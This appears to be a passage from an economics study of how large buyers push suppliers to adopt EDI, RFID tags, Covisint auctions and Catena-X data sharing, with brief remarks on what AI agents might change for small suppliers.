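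Wang and Seidmann find that a subsidy may suit the buyer better than a mandate when the buyer would gain a lot from adoption and its suppliers would pay a lot for it. A mandate can cost the buyer money indirectly, because a maker that cannot afford the 12 may stop supplying. If B quit, the chain would have to buy all 20 loads from A at 30 each.

The buyer doesn't always want every supplier on the network, either. If connecting cost B 40, the chain would have to pay it more than 30 to join, and B's joining would save the chain only 20. The chain does better to connect A and keep sending B paper orders. Wang and Seidmann also conclude that partial adoption can be best for the buyer when adoption costs are high enough. This is hard to reconcile with O'Callaghan and Turner's point that a buyer can close its paper system only when every supplier has left it. If the buyer's paperwork costs fall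 with each supplier that leaves, it can stop before all of them have joined the network, but if it needs the same clerks for the last ten suppliers as for the first thousand, it can't.

Wang and Seidmann predict that EDI will tend to concentrate the supplier market because it widens the cost differences between suppliers, although one might expect cheaper ordering to lead buyers to use more suppliers. In the jam example, A's share of the chain's orders rises from 50 to 55 percent when it is the only supplier to join. Wang and Seidmann offer this effect as one explanation of why many companies cut their number of suppliers after introducing EDI. Their explanation is consistent with those cuts, but companies that were moving to just-in-time delivery in the same years had other reasons to want fewer suppliers.

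### Strategic necessity

By the mid-1980s, almost every major American bank had cash machines. Customers liked them, but because competitors had them too, no bank gained market share or better margins, and the machines seemed only to have raised the industry's costs. Still, a city bank without them would have been at a serious disadvantage. Clemons and Kimbrough (1986), in *Information Systems, Telecommunications, and Their Effects on Industrial Organization*, used the term "strategic necessity" for investments like this, which a firm makes to avoid falling behind.

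Clemons and Kimbrough thought that necessity would be more common than lasting advantage. For an innovator to stay ahead, its customers must adopt the system faster than competitors can copy it, and must then find it costly to switch. A supplier joining a buyer's network is unlikely to meet either condition, since the buyer offers the same network to the supplier's rivals. They also warned that necessity combined with large development costs could drive small firms out of some industries, unless those firms formed consortia to share the expense.

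Barua and Lee (1997), in *An Economic Analysis of the Introduction of an Electronic Data Interchange System*, model one manufacturer and two suppliers. The manufacturer starts an EDI network and gives less business to a supplier that stays out. It can also pay part of a supplier's set-up cost. A supplier may have to join regardless of its own costs, simply because its rival uses the technology efficiently. Depending on how the suppliers compete, the network can be a "beneficial" strategic necessity for a large supplier and an "unfortunate" one for a small supplier.

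The following game is an illustration and much simpler than Barua and Lee's model. Each supplier earns 10 if neither joins. If only one joins, it earns 16 and the other earns 4. If both join, the business splits as before and each earns 10. Joining costs the large supplier 3 and the small one 5. After those costs, they end up with:

| | Small supplier joins | Small supplier stays out |
|---|---|---|
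| Large supplier joins | Large 7, small 5 | Large 13, small 4 |
| Large supplier stays out | Large 4, small 11 | Large 10, small 10 |

Each supplier does better by joining, whatever the other does. Both therefore join, and they end with 7 and 5, down from 10 each. They could agree to stay out, but either would gain by breaking the agreement.

If the small supplier's cost rises from 5 to 7, joining would leave it with 3, so it stays out and keeps 4. That is only 1 less than it got when its cost was 5, but the large supplier now gets 13, which is 6 more than before.

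With the original costs, joining is an unfortunate necessity for both suppliers. To illustrate Barua and Lee's mixed case, suppose the large supplier uses the network well enough to earn 14 when both join, while the small one still earns 10. They end with 11 and 5. Both had to join, but only the large supplier is better off than it would be without the network.

### When penalties and subsidies backfire

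Barua and Lee show that, under certain conditions, increasing the penalty for slow adoption leaves both the manufacturer and the supplier that lags behind worse off, even though the manufacturer pays nothing if the threat speeds up adoption.

The jam chain shows one way this can happen. A has joined. B has not, because connecting would cost it 40, so the chain cuts B's order from 9 loads to 5 and gives the other 4 to A. But A's costs rise as it makes more, and it now needs to be paid 25 a load. The chain then spends 460, compared with 420 before the penalty and 440 when everyone used paper. B's earnings fall from 40.5 to 12.5, but it still refuses to join because joining would leave it with 10.

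If B's cost of connecting had been 30, the same threat would have worked, and the chain would not have had to carry it out. So before a buyer threatens its suppliers, it needs to know roughly what joining would cost them, and it needs other suppliers with room to take the orders. Carmakers may have lacked either that knowledge or those other suppliers, which would help explain why suppliers could ignore the carmakers' EDI deadlines for so long.

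Barua and Lee also find that subsidizing one supplier does not make the other join any sooner, unless the subsidy changes which of them goes first. Nickerson and Owan (2002), in *A Theory of B2B Exchange Formation*, get nearly the opposite result for online exchanges where suppliers bid against one another. In their model, buyers have no use for the exchange until a minimum number of suppliers join. A supplier that joins alone gains nothing, so the suppliers can protect themselves by all staying out. The exchange can break this up by paying a few selected suppliers to join, enough to reach the minimum, which Nickerson and Owan call "divide and conquer". The others must then follow or lose the buyers.

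Suppliers that still do not join the exchange leave the market. The exchange's owner ignores their losses when it sets its fees, so it can profit from an exchange that does more harm than good overall.

The two results differ largely because an auction with one bidder is useless, while an EDI link to one large supplier saves the buyer money from the first day. AI negotiation agents are like EDI in this respect, since an agent can bargain with one supplier at a time. Holding back from adoption as a group would therefore protect suppliers less against an agent than against an auction site.

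The timing of a subsidy matters too. *The Growth of Interorganizational Systems in the Presence of Network Externalities* describes a network that attracts suppliers at first and then stalls, because each supplier gains less as the network grows. The buyer may then do best to subsidize some of the remaining suppliers. But if suppliers expect this, they delay joining, which lowers the buyer's profits. Iacovou and colleagues' advice to pay the heaviest subsidies early would give suppliers no reason to wait.

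### Taking more than the system creates

Seidmann returned to the subject with Arun Sundararajan after buyers had begun sharing sales data as well as orders. Their 1997 paper, *Building and Sustaining Inter-Organizational Information Sharing Relationships*, describes an unnamed maker of over-the-counter medicines. Basic EDI cut the company's average delivery time from 21 days to 5. The company then began using one retailer's sales data to manage its own stock in that retailer's stores, and its inventory turned over far faster. But its managers saw no net benefit from the advanced systems, because the company had taken over ordering work that the retailer used to do and had to meet strict and expensive delivery schedules. One manager complained that the retailer seemed "to have extracted all the benefits of our partnership".

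Seidmann and Sundararajan explain this with a model of one retailer and two identical suppliers. The retailer can put one supplier in charge of a whole product category, which gives that supplier sales data on its rival's products. Suppose the job is worth 8 to whichever supplier gets it, including 3 taken from the rival. Each supplier will pay almost 11 for the job, because a supplier that refuses loses 3 to its rival instead of gaining 8. The retailer collects the winner's payment, and both suppliers end up about 3 worse off than if the retailer had never offered the job.

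The retailer may not even have to share the data. Seidmann and Sundararajan show that the retailer can make both suppliers accept poor terms for managing their own stock by threatening to put one of them in charge.

The result depends on the model's assumption that the retailer proposes terms and the suppliers can only accept or refuse. A supplier that could make counteroffers would probably keep more. Seidmann and Sundararajan expected buyers to extract more as information became cheaper to process, and advised suppliers to sign long contracts, even ones that seemed to offer little benefit, to protect themselves from worse terms later.

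### Which assumptions hold for AI agents

The models of EDI adoption assume that suppliers pay an up-front cost to join, which was true of EDI. With a buyer's AI agent that can read ordinary sentences, a small supplier may need only a web browser, so its set-up cost could be close to zero. Suppliers would still face a set-up cost if the buyer wanted catalogs in its own format, or if they needed their own agents to bargain on equal terms.

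A related assumption is that joining is less of a burden for large firms, and data on AI use are consistent with this. In 2025, 52 percent of large firms in OECD countries used AI, compared with 17 percent of small ones (OECD, 2026). *Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI* (Calvino, Costa and Haerle, 2026) found across 15 countries that the mix of industries does not explain why larger firms use more advanced technology. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) also found deeper adoption among larger companies. It attributes this partly to the cost of data systems, integration and skilled staff, which a large firm can spread over more revenue. This is plausible, but large firms could also adopt more for other reasons, such as having better data.

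Small suppliers could gain because general-purpose AI comes ready-made, so a firm with no computer staff can subscribe to the same model as a multinational. In the OECD's *Generative AI and the SME Workforce*, 31 percent of small and medium-sized firms used generative AI, and firms reported that it helped make up for gaps in skills and shortages of workers. The same weaknesses kept many small firms from using EDI well. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of ChatGPT Enterprise, found that the largest American public companies were the most likely to adopt it, but that larger adopters used it less per employee. However, even the smaller companies in that study were large compared with most suppliers.

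In the two-supplier game, suppose that cheap AI cuts the small supplier's cost of joining from 7 to 1. It now joins and ends with 9, while the large supplier falls from 13 to 7. This removes the large supplier's advantage, but the small supplier still has less than the 10 it had before the network. Even if joining were free for both, each would only get back to 10, and the buyer would keep whatever it saved.

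Whether the gap in AI use between small and large firms is closing depends on how one measures it. ICSB, an association for small business, reports that use among small firms in OECD countries rose from 7 to 17.5 percent between 2023 and 2025, while use among large firms rose from 30.4 to 52.1 percent. The gap widened by 11 percentage points, but large firms were about three times as likely as small ones to use AI in 2025, down from more than four times in 2023. More recent American data look worse for the smallest firms. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that use rose between December 2025 and May 2026 among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones.

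Lack of skills seems to be a bigger obstacle than price. Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026) reports that firms in a euro-area study that used little or no AI most often cited a lack of skills, followed by privacy, ethics and compatibility with existing systems. Smaller firms were also more likely to see AI as irrelevant. OECD's *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (2026) found that small firms were taking up off-the-shelf tools, but lack of time, maintenance costs and skills gaps still hindered effective use of digital tools. So AI appears to have lowered the cost of getting started more than the cost of integration, which was also the expensive part of EDI.

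These surveys count voluntary use of AI for any purpose, but a firm that sees no use for AI today might find one quickly if its largest customer demanded it. The surveys may also miss some informal use, such as an owner pasting a buyer's offer into a chatbot and asking for advice. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18 percent of American firms used AI in a business function, but that workers used it for tasks in 23 percent of firms, sometimes without the firm formally adopting it.

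The assumption least likely to hold for AI agents is that the system only saves clerical work. The jam chain saves 2 a load on paperwork and can never save more. EDI sends both makers' orders equally well once they have it. An AI agent that negotiates can affect the price, and one supplier's agent may be better than another's. Suppose that, when both join, the large supplier's better agent wins it 14 and leaves the small one with 6. Even if joining were free, the small supplier would then have less than the 9 it had when joining cost 1 and the agents were equally good.

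More capable agents could also benefit the small supplier. Both EDI models have a single buyer, so a supplier cannot sell to anyone else. If a general-purpose agent helped the small supplier find and serve other customers, it might earn 8 outside the network instead of 4. At a joining cost of 5, it would then refuse to join unless the buyer paid it more than 3.

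## Walmart's radio-tag mandate

In June 2003 Walmart asked its 100 largest suppliers to put radio tags on the cases and pallets they sent it, starting in January 2005. Few of them could afford to lose Walmart as a customer, and nearly all made some effort to comply. Yet by 2009 the program for its main stores had nearly collapsed. Walmart introduced a stricter mandate in the 2020s, and most of the general merchandise in its American stores must now carry a tag.

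### How the tags work

A radio-frequency identification (RFID) tag has a thin antenna and a chip that stores a number. Retailers use passive tags, which have no battery. A reader sends out radio waves that power any tag within range, and the tag sends back its number. A worker has to scan bar codes one at a time, but a reader can pick up hundreds of tags a second without a clear view of them. A tag also identifies a particular case of shampoo, while a bar code on the case identifies only the product.

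*Does RFID Reduce Out of Stocks?* (Hardgrave, Waller and Miller, 2005, later updated) traces one case of goods through Walmart's system in August 2006. The case arrived at a distribution center late on August 4, went onto the conveyor on the morning of August 9 and reached a store that evening. It stayed in the back room until a worker took it to the sales floor on the afternoon of August 11. The empty carton came back 46 minutes later and went into the box crusher, which had its own RFID reader.

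Walmart learned from the tags where a supplier's goods were and when they moved, but nothing about the supplier's costs. It also shared the readings with suppliers through its supplier portal, so the tags gave it little it could use against them in price talks. Suppliers' objection was to the expense.

### The forecast and the bill

In September 2003 the consultancy AMR Research forecast that Walmart's demand would cost the 100 suppliers more than $2 billion in total. *The Cost of Wal-Mart's RFID Edict* (Collins, 2003) reports that AMR expected a typical manufacturer shipping 50 million cases a year to spend $13 million to $23 million. This included $5 million to $10 million for tags and readers, and $8 million to $13 million for connecting the tags to existing software and storing the data. Walmart added to the cost by requiring each tag to carry a code for the store the case was going to,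 so manufacturers couldn't build tags into the packaging and had to add them late in production.

Actual spending was far lower. In early 2005 GlobeSt reported on several surveys of the first suppliers. AMR found that they had spent $1 million to $3 million each, enough for tags, readers and minimal software. Incucomm, a Dallas firm, surveyed the top 100 and 37 other large suppliers and found average spending of just under $500,000 and a median below $200,000.

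These two surveys must have counted different things. If each of the top 100 had spent at least $1 million, the average across all 137 firms would have been at least $730,000, even if the other 37 had spent nothing. Incucomm counted purchases of goods and services, which probably left out the time of suppliers' own staff, and almost half the firms had used in-house teams. eWeek's *Grasping Product Movement, Tighter Collaboration with RFID* (2005) reported a third survey, whose results fall between the other two. About 40 percent of the top 100 had spent $1 million to $2 million, and the rest had spent less.

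Even AMR's own survey found that suppliers had spent less than a quarter of AMR's lowest forecast. Some of the gap arose because suppliers had less tagging to do than AMR had assumed. Tags cost 15 to 20 cents each in 2005, according to Chopra and Sodhi (2006), in *RFID*, so $5 million to $10 million would have paid for tags on a large part of a manufacturer's 50 million cases. Walmart's first phase covered only the goods going to three distribution centers, and Walmart said that suppliers were tagging 65 percent of those on average. The rest was mostly integration work, which most suppliers skipped.

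### Why suppliers did the minimum

Incucomm found only four firms that were making essentially no effort. Forty-seven percent had put together a minimal system themselves. Another 24 percent had hired an outside firm to program and supply tags, which they stuck on before shipping, a method known as "slap and ship" that was the counterpart of "rip and read". Only 20 percent had paid for a system that connected significantly to their other software.

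Most suppliers had little to gain from doing more. Chopra and Sodhi examined each step of the supply chain and concluded that retailers would benefit most. A cereal maker can easily track the few ingredients it buys in bulk, while a retailer receives thousands of products from many suppliers in mixed shipments and saves a great deal of work by reading all the tags at the door. AMR said that most suppliers' inventory records were already as much as 99.9 percent accurate. In field trials cited by Chopra and Sodhi, readers detected pallets with a single tag only 78 percent of the time, so a supplier that relied on the tags might have known less about its stock than before.

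Walmart's own benefit didn't depend on suppliers' software either, because its readers could detect a tag slapped on at the loading dock as well as one from an integrated system. Perhaps for this reason, Walmart was lenient. The research firm Yankee Group found that Walmart accepted this "slap and ship" approach for the time being, exempted some low-value products and was flexible about dates as long as a supplier showed commitment.

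Suppliers also had good reason to wait. Tag standards were still changing, so a company that built a full system in 2004 might have had to replace it soon. AMR reported that many suppliers already considered their spending "throwaway".

A few suppliers went beyond compliance. Bayer connected its tags to its main business software, and Gillette compared its own readings with Walmart's. Both hoped to profit from the data, but Bayer's project manager, Bob Hurley, still called compliance alone "nothing more than a significant tax on your business". Such companies had the money and staff to use the system well, so they were closer to unmotivated adopters than to coerced ones.

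*Is There a Business Case for RFID?* (2007) argues that the technology's value depends on how deeply a company uses it, and that a company must install it and learn to understand the data before it can profit. If so, slap and ship could never have paid off. That doesn't show that suppliers were wrong to choose it, because the argument starts from the observation that early adopters were struggling to realize the benefits.

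### The store test

Walmart commissioned Hardgrave and colleagues at the University of Arkansas to find out whether tags reduced the number of empty shelves. They compared 12 stores, chosen at random from the 104 that then had RFID, with 12 similar stores without it. From February 14 to September 12, 2005, a contractor's crew walked the stores every day and recorded each empty space on the shelves. The main analysis covered 4,554 products whose cases carried tags.

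The change they tested was small. Workers normally looked for gaps on the shelves and listed the goods to fetch from the back room. After eight weeks of measurement, the test stores began generating these lists automatically from checkout sales and the tags detected in the back room. The automatic lists were limited to ten items per department per day until Walmart removed the cap in late June.

| Period | Weekly out-of-stocks, test stores | Weekly out-of-stocks, control stores |
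|---|---|---|
| Before automatic lists | 474 | 408 |
| Lists capped at ten items | 399 | 406 |
| Lists without a cap | 352 | 387 |

Out-of-stocks fell by 26 percent in the test stores and by 5 percent in the control stores, and Hardgrave and colleagues attributed a reduction of about 21 percent to RFID.

That figure may be too high. The test stores started with more out-of-stocks and so had more room to improve, and by the end they had only 9 percent fewer than the control stores. Changes to a distribution center also disrupted the tagged deliveries to five of the 12 test stores, so the main comparison uses only the other seven. Across the industry, only about a quarter of out-of-stocks occur while the product is in the back room. A 21 percent cut would mean eliminating nearly all of those cases, unless back rooms accounted for a larger share at Walmart.

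The best evidence that the tags helped comes from comparing products within the test stores. Out-of-stocks fell by 5.1 a week among tagged products and by 1.2 among comparable untagged ones, about the same drop as in the control stores. Neither store staff nor the crews knew which products had tags. The effect was therefore probably real, though its size is uncertain.

The study cites an estimate that empty shelves cost retailers about 3.4 percent of their sales and suppliers about 2.6 percent. If RFID removed 21 percent of those losses, a retailer would sell about 0.7 percent more and a supplier about 0.5 percent more. A manufacturer selling $200 million of goods a year through Walmart would gain about $1.1 million in sales, but only once every store was using the tags. At an assumed profit of 30 cents on each extra dollar, it would earn about $330,000 more a year. A supplier that had spent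 $200,000 on slap and ship might eventually have recovered its money, but one that had spent $13 million would not have unless it also found large savings in its own plants.

Even the $330,000 is too high, because suppliers lose some of these sales to each other. A shopper who finds one brand of soup missing may buy another, so the store loses nothing and a rival gains a sale. When every brand is on the shelf more often, each maker keeps more of its own customers but picks up fewer of its rivals'. Suppliers as a group therefore gain less than the estimate implies. The jam makers in the last section had the same problem.

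### Two dollars, then twelve cents

By 2008 Walmart had reworked the program for its main stores, and suppliers were tagging much less. Sam's Club, its chain of warehouse stores, was stricter. On January 7 it wrote to its suppliers that every full pallet of a single product going to its distribution center in DeSoto, Texas, must carry a tag by the end of the month. RFID Journal's *Sam's Club Tells Suppliers to Tag or Pay* (2008) reported that suppliers would pay $2 for each untagged pallet, rising to $3 in 2009, a fee meant to cover Sam's Club's cost of doing the tagging itself. The letter also set deadlines for 21 other distribution centers and for tagging cases, and required tags on every item on sale by October 2010.

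Suppliers could pay the fee instead of tagging, which capped the cost of refusing. A company sending 5,000 pallets a year to DeSoto could pay $10,000 and leave them untagged. Some suppliers were considering this, according to Supply Chain Digest's *Wal-Mart Finds Do-It-Yourself may be Easiest Path for RFID Enablement* (2009). They worried mainly about the extra steps and complexity that tagging would add for a small part of their business, more than about the price of tags or printers.

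In January 2009 Sam's Club cut the fee to 12 cents a pallet. RFID Journal's *Sam's Club Reduces Tagging Fee* (2009) explains that it could afford the cut because it had found a way to tag pallets without extra labor. Sam's Club already put its own bar-code label on every pallet that arrived, and during 2008 it changed the process at DeSoto so that the label it printed for any untagged pallet had a tag built in. Simon Langford, who ran RFID at Walmart, said that 12 cents was the net cost. The company with 5,000 pallets now owed $600 a year, and for most suppliers paying the fee was cheaper than tagging.

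Walmart had spent more than five years asking suppliers to attach the tags, though it could tag pallets, at least, far more cheaply itself. Each supplier would have had to add a step for one customer, while Sam's Club was already handling every pallet. Sam's Club still charged suppliers the 12 cents, but giving the job to the party that could do it most cheaply left much less to argue over. The same reasoning applies to the shelving firm that had to reformat its product data for the chain's AI agent. If the chain's own software can convert the catalog for pennies, requiring the firm to do it saves the chain a little money and costs the firm much more.

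If Sam's Club tagged goods on arrival, it couldn't use the tags to check in the delivery, and it could hardly open every case to tag the contents. RFID Journal's *Sam's Club Letter Outlines Changes to RFID Requirements* (2009) reported that the company had made case tagging optional and that its timetable for tagging items was "under review".

### Why the first mandate failed

For cheap goods, the tags probably cost more than they were worth. Suppose a case of soup sells for $30 and the retailer keeps a quarter of each extra dollar of sales. If the store test was right, a tag on each case raises sales by about 0.7 percent, or 21 cents a case, and the retailer keeps 5 cents of that. Even if the manufacturer gained another 5 cents, the total would not cover a tag at 15 to 20 cents, let alone the work of attaching it. This estimate leaves out the labor that tags saved in stores. On a $300 case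 of DVDs, the retailer would gain about 53 cents, which could cover the tag. AMR accordingly advised companies to start with electronics, drugs and expensive clothing, but Walmart started with its largest suppliers, many of which sold groceries and household goods.

Those suppliers were also the ones Walmart would have found hardest to do without. The first group included Procter & Gamble, Gillette, Kimberly-Clark and Kraft. Each depended heavily on Walmart, but shoppers would have been disappointed not to find their brands, so a threat to drop them over a tag would have been hard to believe. In Emerson's terms, each side had power over the other because each depended on the other.

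Tagging also never reached the volume that would have made it cheap. Supply Chain Digest describes a "tipping point" at which a manufacturer has to tag so many cases that it can tag all of them on the production line, which costs much less than tagging by hand in the warehouse. Suppliers would have needed several large customers to get there. Target, Albertson's and Best Buy had followed Walmart with their own demands, but by 2009, according to Supply Chain Digest, no other American retailer was carrying out a program, so tagging remained a relationship-specific investment in supplying Walmart.

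Walmart was large enough to get 97 percent of its leading suppliers to take some action on radio tags, but not to make them invest in a system that mostly benefited Walmart. Walmart chose to postpone deadlines and accept minimal compliance.

### The mandate that came back

Walmart brought back radio tags in 2020, starting with clothing. This time the tags go on individual items, such as a shirt or a toaster. Clothes suit tagging better than soup does because each item is worth more and shoppers move clothes around the store. Online shopping had also given retailers a stronger reason to want accurate stock records, since a store can't promise a customer a shirt for pickup unless it knows it has one.

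Tag prices had also fallen by about 80 percent in ten years, according to a finding by the consultancy McKinsey cited in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's 2022 article *Walmart expands RFID tag system*. But the total cost can still rise, because the new mandate requires more tags. An 80 percent cut from the 2005 price of 15 to 20 cents would make a tag cost 3 or 4 cents. A case of 24 toys needed one tag under the old mandate and needs 24 under the new one. The tags for that case would therefore cost 72 to 96 cents.

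Suppliers have complied anyway, partly because Walmart is no longer alone. Target and several other chains were ahead of it in using RFID, and the newspaper cites a 2020 survey in which 47 percent of North American retailers had fully adopted the technology. A toy maker can use the same kind of tag for several customers, and it couldn't avoid tagging by leaving Walmart. The tag also no longer needs a store code. It holds only the product's number and a serial number, so a packaging company can build it into the box or label before the product is packed. Packaging companies can do this cheaply, but the 2003 mandate had prevented suppliers from leaving the job to them.

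The new rules are also much more detailed. Walmart (2024) sets no minimum price for general merchandise, so even a cheap notebook needs a tag. Suppliers may use only approved tag models from a list of nine manufacturers. Before shipping, they must send samples to a laboratory at Auburn University, and each brand, packaging type and tag position needs its own approval. Suppliers also pay for any tagging errors found in stores. Those using older approved models had to switch to a new one by August 2025, much as General Motors' suppliers once had to change message formats. The rules do not let suppliers pay a fee instead of tagging.

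The approved list limits suppliers' choice of tags. But testing the tags in advance deals with the poor readings they feared in 2003, and makes it much harder for suppliers to attach whatever tag is available.

According to Walmart's *Overview, Scope, and Benefits of the RFID Program*, tags have been compulsory since September 2022 for toys, sporting goods, electronics, furniture and most household goods, and since February 2024 for books, stationery, hardware, paint, car products and crafts, among others. Goods that suppliers ship directly to customers are exempt, as are goods from outside sellers that use Walmart's warehouses. Walmart (2024) drafted rules for cosmetics, pet supplies, over-the-counter medicines and baby products, which may come next, but according to the program page, suppliers of these products don't need to do anything yet. Walmart (2025) also announced tags that work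 in cold, damp conditions, for meat, bakery and deli products, though Packaging World's *Walmart Taps AI, RFID, and PCR to Cut Waste Across its Operations* describes their use as a test.

The retailer still gets most of the benefit from the tags. In Packaging World's *Pilot from Walmart, Hanes/Gildan Teaches Cartons to Talk via RFID, 2D*, Jonathan Gregory of GS1 US, the body that manages bar-code standards, said that the value of tags often arises in the store while much of the cost falls on the brand owner. Gregory led a trial in early 2026 meant to change this. Hanesbrands shipped about 30,000 cartons of clothing to Walmart, each with a tag that let readers along the way report its position to a shared database. When a retailer claims that a carton arrived short, a supplier usually has only its own records to dispute the claim. The readings let Hanes show what it had packed and where the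 carton had gone. Dan Hardy, its director of customer operations, called such disputes a "multimillion-dollar issue" for the company.

RFID readers detected almost every item at the distribution centers and 97 percent in the stores. But this was a single trial by a willing supplier that already owned the equipment, and few other suppliers seem as keen. Justin Patton, who directs the Auburn laboratory, joked that conference organizers can call several retailers to talk about RFID but call Dan when they need a supplier.

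## Networks owned by the buyers: Covisint and Catena-X

Suppliers found Walmart's second tag mandate easier to accept partly because other retailers used the same tags. Carmakers have twice gone further and built a single system for the suppliers they share. General Motors, Ford and DaimlerChrysler founded Covisint, an online marketplace for car parts, in 2000 and sold the last of it in 2004. German companies started Catena-X, a network for sharing data, in 2021, and by 2026 it connected more than 1,000 firms.

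A system like this should spare a supplier the cost of a separate interface for each customer. It could also help competing buyers act together, and many parts makers suspected that this was Covisint's purpose.

### Covisint's auctions

Covisint's founders wanted carmakers and suppliers to design parts, manage deliveries and buy from one another on one website, but buying soon dominated. According to IT World Canada, General Motors committed $96 billion through Covisint in one year. This was more than the $86 billion it normally spent on all its purchases in a year, because it included contracts for several years ahead.

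Covisint's main tool was the online reverse auction, in which suppliers compete by lowering their prices. The buyer announces what it wants and how much, and invites suppliers to bid at a set time. Suppliers can see competing bids and respond to them until the auction closes if the bidding is open, but not if it is sealed.

Suppose a carmaker has been paying 92 cents each for brackets from a supplier that would accept 80. It invites that supplier and two others, whose lowest acceptable prices are 85 and 95 cents, to an open auction. The two others drop out as the price falls below their limits, and the original supplier wins at just under 85 cents. It keeps the contract but loses more than half of its margin. The carmaker also learns roughly what the two losers would have accepted.

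Suppliers can do even worse if they misjudge their costs. Sandy Jap, a marketing professor at Emory University, told Emory Business that most large firms had come to rely on reverse auctions for some purchases. The winner of such an auction may be the bidder that most underestimated the cost of the job.

Buyers liked the savings from online auctions. In 2001, General Electric expected to save more than $600 million, or about 5 percent, by putting $12 billion of contracts up for bid. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Potential Pitfalls of E-Auctions* contrasted that forecast with a 2001 working paper by Jap, who warned that auctions could damage a buyer's long-term performance by creating distrust among its suppliers.

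Jap studied six auctions at a large industrial manufacturer, covering various products and using either open or sealed bids. Open bidding saved the buyer money but made suppliers more suspicious that it was taking advantage of them. These were quasi-experiments without random assignment, so differences between the products may explain part of the result. Jap could also measure only short-term effects, and suppliers that resent an auction may still bid in later ones because they need the work.

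Charki and Josserand (2008), in *Online Reverse Auctions and the Dynamics of Trust*, found distrust in retail too. They attributed it to the loss of personal contact when bidding moves online, with technical problems and rumors also playing an important part. Many rumors circulated about Covisint as well. Just Auto reported stories of "phantom" auctions, which carmakers supposedly held to find the lowest price for a part without awarding a contract. Even if the stories were false, a losing bidder could not have told an honest auction from a phantom one.

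### What the regulator decided

The US Federal Trade Commission examined whether forming Covisint would violate Section 7 of the Clayton Act, which bans mergers and joint ventures that may substantially lessen competition. Renault and Nissan had joined the project by then, and the five carmakers made about half of the world's cars. In September 2000 the FTC (2000) voted four to none to close its investigation.

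The FTC's decision to close its investigation gave suppliers little reassurance. Covisint had not yet adopted bylaws, operating rules or terms of access, so the agency could not tell how the exchange would affect competition. The FTC reserved the right to act later and told the carmakers' lawyers in its closing letter not to treat the decision as a finding that no violation had occurred.

Buyers could also use Covisint to push down suppliers' prices without agreeing on a price among themselves. Professor Ravi Aron pointed out to Knowledge at Wharton that a buyer could choose a reverse auction, announce a quantity and let suppliers underbid each other. It could then say that it had discovered the price, not fixed it. One carmaker could do this alone, so much of what suppliers feared from Covisint did not depend on the carmakers cooperating.

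### Why Covisint failed

Suppliers did bid on Covisint when a contract depended on it, as General Motors' spending shows, but they were much less willing to make it their own system for trading with everyone else. *Endgame for Covisint* says they were suspicious of the prospect of carmakers pooling as much as $500 billion of purchasing power. Thomas Stallkamp, a former president of Chrysler, similarly said in MHL News' *Covisint follows the road less traveled by* that suppliers already felt squeezed by the carmakers before Covisint arrived. He called it "a horrible idea" but thought that data exchanges were fine.

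The carmakers weren't fully committed either. Ford, General Motors and DaimlerChrysler all set up their own purchasing systems, according to E-Commerce Times' *Idling Covisint Drives Home E-Marketplace Challenges*. Peugeot-Citroën joined Covisint but said its own site would remain the "single point of entry" for suppliers. Suppliers selling to several carmakers therefore had to learn Covisint as well as the carmakers' private portals, and they didn't get the promised saving.

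Gerst and Bunduchi (2007), in *Intraorganisational power and the adoption of interorganisational IT innovations*, note that most accounts of Covisint blame conflicts between companies. They instead study how power was distributed inside the organizations developing and adopting it. Private portals are a good reason to look there, because a purchasing department that had built its own system had little reason to give it up for one it shared with competitors.

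*Covisint fails to move up into the fast lane* (Grant, 2002) reported that, two years after the launch, the industry was still waiting for the promised transformation. Covisint dropped its catalogs in October 2003 and then sold its auction business. European Rubber Journal's *Covisint's exit from auctions not likely to have big impact* reported that auctions had shrunk from 70 to 40 percent of its business in about a year, and that the three Detroit carmakers had put at least $270 million into the company. The carmakers sold what was left, mainly a service for sending messages between firms, to the software company Compuware in 2004 for a small sum.

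### How Catena-X shares data

Catena-X members exchange information such as quality certificates, carbon footprints and reports of defective parts. The network has no auctions and no central marketplace for parts. Twenty-eight companies founded the consortium in 2021 and developed open-source software for it with around €110 million from the German economics ministry, according to Porsche's *The Supply Chain — Reimagined*.

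Each company keeps its data on its own systems or with a provider of its choice. When a carmaker wants the carbon footprint of a bracket, its software, called a connector, contacts the bracket maker's connector. The bracket maker has attached machine-readable conditions to the file, such as who may have it and for what purpose. If the carmaker accepts them, the two connectors agree a contract and the file goes directly to the carmaker. A separate permission can let the carmaker pass the file to its affiliated companies, according to Catena-X's *New Contract Components*.

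This protects a supplier well against strangers and rivals, but much less against its own customer. Catena-X's *Guidance Contract Modularization* lets each provider decide what to share, with whom, on what terms and for how long. A firm that makes 60 percent of its sales to one carmaker can use this freedom only if it can risk annoying that carmaker. Once the carmaker has the file, only the contract limits what its staff do with it.

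*Five Years of Catena-X*, by the consultancy MHP, includes capacity but not prices in its examples of shared data. A buyer that knows a supplier has idle machines can make a good guess at how badly the supplier needs the order.

Carmakers also want to see further down the supply chain. At present each firm deals only with its direct suppliers and customers, a rule known as one-up/one-down. Manufacturing Digital (2026) quoted BMW vice president Nadine Philipp as saying that seeing every stage was "definitely the vision", but that too few firms had joined to make this possible. In October 2026 the association behind Catena-X invited applications for a group on this problem, whose brief includes protecting business secrets. Parts makers have reason to follow its work, because a carmaker that knew where they bought their steel could estimate their costs or buy directly from the steelmaker.

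Control of Catena-X is spread more widely than control of Covisint was. Carmakers, suppliers such as Magna, and technology companies such as Microsoft and Huawei are all members of the association, and the members elect its board. Cofinity-X, a joint venture of carmakers, suppliers and technology firms, runs the main gateway. The network is therefore not owned by the buyers alone. But more than 300 experts write its standards in over 40 working groups, and a firm of forty people can rarely spare an engineer to join one.

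### What joining costs a small supplier

BMW started with certificates, such as proof that a factory meets the ISO 9001 quality standard. Suppliers used to upload these to each customer's portal. Cofinity-X's *Catena-X the new standard for all future supplier tenders* estimates that a medium-sized supplier would save €3,300 a year in staff time by uploading them once.

That estimate assumes that a supplier uploads five types of certificate to 20 customer portals, and that each upload takes an hour of staff time at €35. The uploads then cost €3,500 a year, and Catena-X saves 95 percent of that. A small firm that shares the four certificates BMW asks for, and has no other customer on the network, would save about €130 a year. The larger saving would require all 20 customers to accept certificates through Catena-X.

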